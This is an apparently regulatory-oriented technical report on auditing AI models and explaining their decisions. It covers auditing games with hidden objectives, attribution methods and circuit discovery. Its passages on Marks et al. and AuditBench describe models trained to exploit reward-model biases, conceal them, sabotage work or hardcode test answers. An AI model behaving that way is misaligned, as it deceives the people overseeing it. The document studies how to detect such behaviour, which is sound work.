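This is accurate and more detailed than the form's example, "a transformer architecture". Suppose two developers each train a network of this design from scratch. One uses ordinary English text. The other uses the same text, except that a program has changed every sentence like the one about Mary and John so that John gives the drink to John. The first network should learn to continue with "Mary" and the second with "John".

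The architecture entries for the two networks would be the same word for word. The parameter counts would also match, at 1.2 × 10^8 to two significant figures. The descriptions of the training process would be the same because both networks started from random weights and learned to predict the next token. Only the entries on data could differ. The entry on the scope of the data has a suggested length of 200 words and covers matters such as domain, geography and language, but "English text on general subjects" would be true of both networks.

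An examiner could tell the networks apart with a single query if they thought to try such a sentence. If the second developer had changed the network's responses only to sentences that also mention one particular shop, the examiner could send thousands of queries and never notice.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built real models that differ in this way. They trained 56 versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions withhold information when a user might harm animals, others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others invent citations on AI safety. A 20-word description of the architecture would be identical for all 56.

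Ordinary software is easier to inspect in this respect. If a lender's program contains the line "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income", an inspector who finds the line knows the rule and can see if someone later changes 40 to 50. Large programs can be very hard to follow, but the rule is somewhere in the text. A neural network's source code is mostly instructions to multiply and add numbers, plus a command to load the weights from a separate file. The same code would run both the "Mary" network and the "John" network. An authority that obtained only the source code would learn much less than it would about a conventional program, so it is important that the Commission's new regulation explicitly mentions weights.

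### What examiners find with more access

Besides reading a description of a model, an examiner may be able to query it, inspect its weights and activations, or search its training data. Researchers try to measure how much such access helps with *auditing games*, in which one team builds a model with a hidden flaw and others try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes the best-known of these games.

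The flaw concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a model on specially written documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or contain needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the hidden objective.

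Anyone who could query the model in unusual ways could find some clues. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. These rates are low, but a computer can draw thousands of samples.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people can't play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer. In July 2025 the company therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings,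 the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success, but it had also used this game to develop the agent, which may make the result look better than it is.

Annex VII lets a notified body see the training data well before it may ask for the trained model. The Commission's list of possible forms of access to general-purpose models doesn't mention training data, although the list is open-ended.

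Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. Their version revealed its objective less readily than the original. After training against disclosure, it almost never revealed the objective under automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew the biases, and the two unusual ways of querying also failed. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features, to examine the 20 features with the strongest total activation on the assistant's marker in the text. One was active when the model recommended films, encouraged voting or wrote needless decimals, and also on the documents that had taught it about the biases.

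This looks like a common mechanism behind habits that seem unrelated in the model's outputs. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so an examiner who didn't know what to look for might have labelled it "chemistry" and investigated no further. The replication did not include an auditing game, so it does not show whether the feature would have helped a team.

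AuditBench gives a less favourable picture of internal access. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools only queried the model, in ways that a normal chat window doesn't allow. Success rose to 51.6% when the agent could write the opening words of the model's answer, to 53.2% when it could have the model write the user's messages, and to 58.0% when it could have the model continue plain text. In all three cases another AI model generated a wide range of prompts, and without this help the same methods did no better than chat.

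Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on those trained most strongly against disclosure, apparently because noisy results distracted the agent. There were exceptions, such as a model with a bias against AI regulation. The agent recognised this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, though with two of the query methods it did so in 15.

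This is not easy to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier result. Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder partly on the documents about the biases, whereas AuditBench used a general one, and its agent couldn't search the training data. AuditBench's low scores for internal tools may also partly reflect the agent, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools. But the agent knew there was something to find, which an authority usually doesn't, and the researchers warn that behaviours implanted by such narrow training may be easier to detect than those that arise on their own.

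Sabotage is easier to detect when a model does not conceal it. In January 2026, Anthropic ran a light version of its pre-release audit on five models. It had trained three of them to sabotage work, for example by deleting data, but had not trained them to conceal it. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three, with no false positives.

Even good internal evidence is of little use if the examiner doesn't know how to use it. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely outputs the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to find the cheating.

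## Finding which inputs moved a decision

The AuditBench tools that worked best only sent queries to a model and read its answers. An organisation that must explain a refusal can do much the same with its own network by changing an input, running the network again and comparing the outputs. *Input attribution* turns such comparisons into a score for how much each input contributed to one output. Researchers in this area usually call the inputs "features", which is confusing because the word also means a direction in a network's activations.

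The methods can give different answers even for a very short formula. Suppose a bank computes

score = min(x1, 2·x2)

where x1 measures an applicant's income, x2 measures her savings, and min takes the smaller of two numbers. The bank approves applications that score at least 1.5. One applicant has x1 = x2 = 1, so her score is min(1, 2) = 1 and the bank refuses her. A network can compute this score with a single neuron, as x1 − max(0, x1 − 2·x2).

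Her income caps the score at 1, so more savings alone never help. If her income rises to 1.5, the bank approves her. An explanation of the refusal should lead her to conclude that her income is the obstacle, or at least not mislead her about it.

### Gradients

The gradient lists how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x1, …, ∂f/∂xn)

For the refused applicant, the gradient is (1, 0), which means that a small rise in income raises her score by the same amount and a small change in savings has no effect. Gradients are easy to compute because the software used to train a network already computes them. The same calculation works for activations, so it is a quick way to look for influential connections inside a network.

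The analyst has to choose which output to differentiate. A probability is closer to the decision, but it barely moves when the network is already almost certain, so every gradient is close to zero. A logit doesn't flatten out like this, though it means less to an applicant. The analyst also has to choose whether to multiply each derivative by the input's value, as analysts commonly do with the coefficients of a linear model. The product is a rough estimate of what the input contributed, while the derivative alone is better for estimating the effect of a small change in the input.

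A gradient describes how the score changes only near one point. If the applicant's income rose to 3, extrapolating from the gradient would give a score of 3, but the real score would be 2 because her savings would limit it. At an income of 3, the gradient is (0, 2), so income gets no credit, even though an applicant with no income would score zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regarded this as a basic defect. If an input and a reference case differ in one respect and get different outputs, they argued, that respect must receive some credit. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′, called the *baseline*, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

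IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With the baseline (0, 0), an applicant with no income and no savings, the line to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the score is min(α, 2α) = α. The gradient along this line is (1, 0), so the attributions are (1, 0) and the whole score is attributed to income.

They add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This property, *completeness*, holds for any baseline, so the analyst can use it to check the arithmetic. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise adding points if the total is too far off.

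The choice of baseline matters more. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. It is less obvious what would convey an absence of signal in a loan application, because an income of zero is itself informative about the applicant.

The analyst can also choose the path. The straight line is the simplest, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others have tried different paths, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). General principles don't settle which path to use. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers the score x1·x2 and a move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the score is zero at both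 ends. A path through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives x1 a credit of 1 and x2 a credit of −1. These credits are odd, but they satisfy completeness and three other axioms that researchers use to justify path methods.

The method occasionally gives no answer. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the gradient may not exist along the path in networks with functions such as max. At the bank, this happens for an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.5. Income equals twice savings everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), and that is where the formula switches from one input to the other. Software will still print a number, but it depends on how the programmers chose to treat ties.

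Even so, the method has revealed real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the network treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's design.

### Shapley values and SHAP

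The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. Applied to a model, the method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each adds:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known. For the bank, v(S) is the score with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the others. With the baseline (0, 0), adding income first gives min(1, 0) = 0, so income adds nothing. Adding savings then raises the score to 1. In the other order, savings add nothing and income adds 1. The average over the two orders is (0.5, 0.5).

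So integrated gradients give income all the credit, and Shapley values give it half. Both calculations are correct. Integrated gradients follow a straight line along which income and savings rise together, and because savings count double, they never limit the score. The Shapley calculation raises one input at a time, and the score rises only after both have been raised, so they share the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss nearly the same example, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The choice is easier for this applicant, because giving savings half the credit is a fair account of how the score gets from 0 to 1 but a poor guide to raising it from 1 to 1.5.

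In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the popular method SHAP on Shapley values. They proved that, among methods that add up one contribution per input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions sum to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other inputs are present. The theorem is a strong argument for the formula, but it does not specify v, the value assigned to each subset of the inputs. A network needs a number for every input, so the analyst has to decide how to compute an output when an input such as someone's income is treated as unknown.

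One option is a single baseline, as above, and the result can then depend entirely on who serves as the baseline.

| Baseline (income, savings) | Baseline's score | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

With the baseline (1, 0), both methods give all the credit to savings, the input that can't help her. The first three baselines all score zero, so the advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero doesn't help in choosing between them. Comparing her with any of these three explains why her score is 1 and not 0, but she wants to know why it isn't 1.5. The last baseline is an applicant who just passes. She scores half a point less than that applicant, and both methods attribute the whole shortfall to income. This baseline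 seems the best of the four for explaining a refusal, and American credit rules accept a similar comparison with applicants who just passed.

A second option is to average over many real people, so that no one person is the standard. If half the comparison group is at (0, 0) and half at (0, 1), the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). The bank should say who was in the group, because a different mix would give different numbers. This *interventional* version can also give the network combinations of inputs that no applicant has, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

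The *conditional* version avoids impossible people by averaging only over those who share the known values. But it is harder to estimate, and it can credit inputs that the model ignores. Suppose everyone has savings of 1, half the applicants have an income of 0 and half an income of 1, and the file contains a third number that always equals income but doesn't enter the formula. The interventional version gives income 0.5 and the third number 0. The conditional version gives each 0.25, because either one reveals the other's value. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but suggested simplifying the calculation by treating the inputs as independent, which leads to the interventional version. The interventional version is the safer choice for a company that has to describe the procedure it "actually applied", because it never credits an unused input.

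Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of inputs. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so most software scores only a sample of them.

### LIME's local stand-in

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another approach. Their method, LIME, creates many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

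L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where L measures how far g departs from the real model f, π_x weights the copies by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. If g is linear, its coefficients are the attributions.

The analyst has to choose how far the copies' inputs can differ from the applicant's. If both inputs stay within a third of her values, income always sets the score, and LIME returns coefficients of exactly 1 for income and 0 for savings. If they range evenly from 0 to 2, with equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.75 for income and 0.375 for savings. A wide range covers changes she might realistically make, but the fit is less accurate near her actual values than with a narrow range, because the score is not linear across the wide range.

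LIME often switches inputs on and off instead of varying their numbers, where "off" means some neutral value. If that value is zero, the four combinations score 0, 0, 0 and 1. An equally weighted fit gives each input 0.5, and the fitted line predicts a score of 0.75 for the applicant, whose real score is 1. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for such mismatches, which they blamed on weights chosen by rule of thumb. They derived the weights that make the same kind of fit reproduce Shapley values.

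The fit also needs a target, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the options. Probabilities are closest to the decision, but a straight line can predict impossible values below 0 or above 1. Logits avoid this problem but are further removed from what the applicant experiences. Forcing the line's output to stay between 0 and 1 solves both problems but makes the coefficients harder to read. LIME also draws its copies at random, so a second run can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty.

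### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed to tell people what would have changed the result, which is also what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. In the usual formulation, the analyst looks for the smallest change v that produces the other decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

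For the refused applicant, the answer is v = (0.5, 0), which raises income to 1.5 and leaves savings unchanged. Finding v requires neither a baseline nor dividing credit among the inputs.

The analyst must choose how to measure the size of a change, such as how many months of employment count as much as a thousand euros of savings. Dividing each input by its usual spread among applicants treats the inputs evenly. Weighting by effort is more useful to the applicant, but someone has to guess how hard each change is. The analyst also decides which inputs may change. It makes sense to exclude age if the applicant wants advice, since she can't change it, but not if she suspects that the bank refused her because of it.

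Looking for a change in one input that would reverse the decision keeps the explanation short, but there may be no such change. The applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.5 needs an income of at least 1.5 and savings of at least 0.75, so changing only one of them would not get her approved.

### What the tests found

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for *saliency maps*, the pictures that highlight which pixels mattered to a network. Some widely used methods failed one check, which is to scramble the trained weights and draw the map again. Their maps looked much the same afterward, so the maps couldn't depend on what the network had learned.

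In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often rank the inputs to the same decision differently, and they named this the *disagreement problem*. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The figure is only a rough indication, because it is second-hand and the survey gets at least one other result wrong. Their explanation is still convincing. They attribute the disagreement to the different assumptions each method makes about baselines, paths or neighbourhoods, and the bank's formula behaves as they describe. They argue that every published attribution should state these assumptions.

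A provider can also use some of these assumptions to cheat. To calculate Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0), the bank scores two imaginary people, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If no real customer has zero income or zero savings, the bank could change both scores without affecting any decision. If it gave (1, 0) a score of 1, the applicant's attributions would change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). If it gave (0, 1) a score of 1 instead, they would become (0, 1). Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest provider can exploit artificial test cases to fool both LIME and SHAP. So an authority that receives only a table of attributions can't rule out that the provider manipulated them.

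Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that honest providers face a related problem. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also *linear*, which means that when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near one person, for example that raising her income would help or that it would harm her. If the user sees only the attribution, then

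specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of correctly rejecting it. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The proof, like the manipulation, relies on the freedom to change a model's behaviour away from the person. Complete attribution methods compare the person with a baseline, which may be far away. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the person fixed and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they like. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even though extra income helps the person in one and hurts them in the other. A model needs very little flexibility for this, and ordinary neural networks have more than enough.

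A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction to see how the network responded. They then tested whether the attributions could predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions concern small changes to an input. No method worked well on images.

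These networks were small and are several years old, but the mathematics still holds, and later work has added to it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid. Training a network twice can produce two equally good models, one relying mostly on income and the other on tax. The paper contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stable from one to the other, and complete. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which inputs matter to lending in general. It matters less for an individual refusal, because the applicant is entitled to an account of the model that refused her, and that account ought to change if the bank retrains the model.

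*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on a readable model of heart disease risk whose overall ranking of inputs can be calculated exactly. A sampling version of SHAP came closer to this ranking as the number of samples grew, with a rank correlation of 0.724 at 25 samples and 0.870 at 500. LIME's correlation stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of the ten inputs it ranked highest were in the exact top ten. The ranking averages over many people, so the result doesn't measure how often either method is wrong about an individual. It does suggest that more computing can improve SHAP's estimates but not LIME's.

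### Explanations and simple functions

An explanation can also be correct and still tell its recipient nothing. A group led by Ulrike von Luxburg at the University of Tübingen has made this precise. Their paper first appeared in August 2025 under the title *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*, and its current version is Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

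They start with what the recipient knows. Let F be the set of all models that she thinks the bank might be using. Once she learns her own score f(x₀), she can discard the models that would have given her a different one. The explanation may let her discard more:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀}

The explanation is *informative* if, for some other applicants drawn at random, there is a positive probability that the models in F_explain allow fewer combinations of scores than the models in F_predict. If the two sets allow the same combinations for practically every such group, she has learned nothing about how the bank treats anyone else, including people almost exactly like her.

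The main theorems show that the result depends on how complicated the model might be. In the table below, a decision tree is a model that applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 1.2, and its depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any one person.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
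| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | A function whose slope is limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP, interventional | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | (No such result) | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

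To prove this for gradients, take any model g that the applicant considered possible after hearing her score, and any finite group of other people drawn at random. With continuous data, nobody in the group matches her exactly, so some small circle around her contains none of them. Build a new model that copies the bank's model near her, follows g outside the circle, and joins the two smoothly in between. The new model has the right score and gradient at her position but treats everyone in the group as g does, so the gradient rules out nothing about how the bank's model treats them. This construction fails if there is a limit on how abruptly the slope can change, because the gradient must then hold approximately for her neighbours as well.

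SHAP uses information from further away, so a circle isn't enough. The values at (1, 1) depend on the average score and on people who share at least one exact value with her, either an income of exactly 1 or savings of exactly 1. When the inputs are continuous, randomly drawn people almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore give each randomly drawn person a tiny region with any score, without changing the SHAP values. Günther and colleagues show that more explanations don't help either, as long as their number is finite.

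The original title is slightly overstated, since the nearest counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models. If the closest successful application is 0.5 away from the refused one, every application closer than that would also be refused. But Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches by trial and error and isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual.

The theorems have other limits. The SHAP result assumes continuous inputs, but credit files contain many items, such as housing type or number of children, for which thousands of applicants have exactly the same value. An explanation also counts as informative only if it excludes some model with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave to future work explanations that make some models much less likely without excluding any. They deal only with tabular data, not with text or language models. Finally,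 the theorems concern someone who has only the explanation, whereas the bank has the network and can test whether it behaves simply around a particular applicant.

### Adding a valid interpretation

A second paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proposes a remedy that uses this last point: whoever provides an explanation should also work out which conclusions it supports and state them in plain language. Von Luxburg is due to present both results on 9 December 2026 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract published by NeurIPS (2026) applies them to the AI Act and questions the legal use of post-hoc explanations for complex models.

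The paper's example is a 32-year-old woman whom a bank advises to increase her account balance by $10,000, which she plans to save over two years. Without noticing, she assumes that an even larger balance would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that it applies to people like her. All three assumptions can be false for a complicated model. The paper includes a plot of a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, in which a small step beyond the recommended point leads back to a refusal.

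A card would tell her how far she can rely on the advice. The paper's specimen comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 DM, and adds that this will work with any larger amount too, provided that he doesn't open a checking account. His housing makes no difference, but a new job might. For the applicant with the score of 1, a card could read:

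> You would have been approved with an income of 1.5 or more, as long as your savings were at least 0.75. Higher savings alone would not have changed the decision.

Anyone can check this against the formula. It is informative in the technical sense because it describes a whole region, and it is no longer than an ordinary refusal letter.

Cards for SHAP are harder to write. The example card is for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. SHAP values for age may rise steadily across a group of similar patients even though one patient's predicted risk falls when only age changes, because the credit SHAP gives to other inputs also shifts. The card therefore shows how the prediction itself responds when age changes for each of the 50 most similar patients. If the responses differ widely, the doctor can see that the SHAP plot can't be used to judge the effect of age.

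Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and Günther and colleagues suggest user studies. A region is easy to read off a decision tree but much harder to prove for a large network, which may behave differently somewhere between the points the bank tests. A bank that has only sampled the region should say so. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable deployers to interpret the output. They also argue that a deployer could use the cards to write the explanation that Article 86 requires.

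### What a single run can establish

A narrower counterfactual avoids much of this difficulty. "With an income of 1.5 and everything else unchanged, you would have been approved" concerns one point, and the bank can check it by running the same model once. By the definition above, the statement may be uninformative, because a randomly drawn applicant almost never lands on that exact point. But if the bank recorded an applicant's income as 1 when it was 1.5, she needs to know only what the model would have done with the correct figure. The statement becomes risky when she treats it as advice for the next two years.

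Running the model repeatedly can establish more. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend dropping general-purpose attributions and testing the specific question directly. One of their examples tests whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, for models whose slope is at most 1. About 20,000 runs, a trivial amount of computation for a typical scoring network, detect such a sensitivity with over 90% probability, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the question has to be narrow.

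For some models, it is possible to prove which inputs were enough for the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) belongs to a line of research that defines an explanation as a set of inputs sufficient for the result, whatever values the others take. An income of 1 is sufficient for the bank's refusal because no amount of savings can lift the score above 1, whereas someone with savings of 1 would pass with a higher income. This gives the applicant the answer they needed without a baseline, a path or a neighbourhood. But the proof has to cover every possible value of the remaining inputs, so the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network.

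All these statements describe what the model does, but an applicant may have grounds to object to a decision even when the description is accurate. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), by Freiesleben, Meding and König, separates advice on how to get a different result from evidence that the decision was wrong. They argue that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited use as such evidence. In their example, a lender turns someone down because she lives in a neighbourhood where many people default. A true counterfactual about her income would not reveal that reason. If she asks about her address, the lender can change that input and run the model again. The lender can't do the same for her ethnic origin if the network infers it from other inputs, because her file has no entry for it.

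## Finding which internal components carried a behaviour

A lender can change the activations inside its network even if an applicant's file has no entry for ethnic origin. Suppose two applications are identical except that the names suggest different origins, and the network scores them differently. Some activations must differ between the two runs, and the lender can copy them one at a time from one run into the other to see which change the score. *Circuit discovery* is a systematic version of this experiment, in which the analyst picks a behaviour, intervenes on many parts of the network, and keeps the parts that affect that behaviour.

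*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that earlier studies shared. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, a way to measure it and how finely to divide the network. Then they patch activations until they have discarded every part they can. Each of these choices affects which parts remain.

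### The behaviour, the measure and the prompts

The best-known case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". They generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the behaviour by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

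Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on the probability of "Mary" as the measure. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions roughly add up in logits, but not in probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A yes-or-no measure, such as whether "Mary" is the top answer, is even worse for exploring a network, as the bank's three units showed. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only predicts that some name comes next.

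The logit difference can mislead when a model is confident in the wrong name. A patch that simply damages the model makes it less confident, so the logit difference rises as if the patch had helped. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend computing several measures and comparing them. One alternative is the *KL divergence*, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the intervention and is zero only if none of them has changed.

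The analyst then pairs each *clean* prompt with a *corrupted* prompt in which the behaviour is absent or different. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, so the experiment can find only components that respond to the differences between them. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name is the obvious answer. This reveals every component that deals with the names. Changing only the giver, from John to Mary, reveals components that track which of the two people receives the drink. Swapping "Mary" and "John" at the start reveals components that depend on the names' positions.

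The same approach works for behaviours closer to discrimination law. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) paired the prompt "The nurse said that" with "The man said that" to find what makes GPT-2 small continue with "she". They measured the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

### How finely to divide the network

An analyst can intervene on a whole layer, on a single head or neuron, or on an *edge*, the connection through which one component's output reaches another. The analyst can also limit any of these interventions to one position in the text. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces and dividing only those that matter.

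GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but it has 32,491 edges. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each one receives input from all the components before it. Hanna and colleagues, who give this figure, also count a head's inputs separately for the *query*, *key* and *value*. The query and key together determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them.

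Dividing a network into smaller units can change the interpretation as well as the amount of work. Conmy and colleagues studied a small model that completes the documentation of Python programs. One attention head in that model does different jobs at two positions in the text, and an analysis that treats the head as a single unit can't separate them.

### Removing a part

To remove a component, the analyst replaces its activation A(x) on prompt x with another value. The main options are:

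| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the behaviour survive if the component outputs nothing at all? |
| Mean | The average of A over a set of prompts | Does it survive without whatever varies between those prompts? |
| Resample | A(x′) for another prompt x′ drawn at random | Does it survive a value that belongs to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | A(x′) for the corrupted prompt paired with x | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts? |
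| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | How well could the model do with no information from the component? |

Wang and colleagues used means, but computed them on the sentences with three unrelated names. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which is useful for the task. They also computed the means separately for each template, which kept the grammar of each sentence intact.

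Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that a replacement can do. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the analyst wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. Later parts of the network may then process a different prompt in effect, or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the constant

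a* = argmin_a E[ 𝓛(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

where M(X) is the full model's prediction for a random prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and 𝓛 measures the gap between them. By definition, no other constant does less damage on average, and Li and Janson prove that no random value chosen independently of the prompt does either. Any additional damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

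On the IOI task, for the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as replacing it with the mean and 11.1% as much as replacing it with zero. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation here therefore seems to reflect disruption rather than the component's importance. The choice of method also affected how components ranked. The ranking under optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with only 0.590 for zero ablation.

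Counterfactual ablation avoids much of the spoofing because the paired prompts share most of their words, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for most purposes. However, Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for some behaviours. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that changing the measure or the type of corruption could change the result.

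### The direction of a patch

An analyst with a pair of prompts can copy activations in either direction. *Noising* copies them from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows which ones the behaviour needs. *Denoising* copies them from the clean run into the corrupted run and shows which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. As the AND and OR arrangements showed, each method can miss parts that the other finds.

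Noising and denoising also differ when components act one after another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already includes the head's effect, so the head never shows up as sufficient. Noising identifies both components. An analyst who only denoises might report that a single neuron was responsible, when it was the last stage of a longer computation.

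Neither direction shows whether a component acts directly on the output or through other components. Wang and colleagues developed *path patching* for this. To measure the direct effect of head h on a receiver r, which may be another head's query or the final logits, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, and record all activations.
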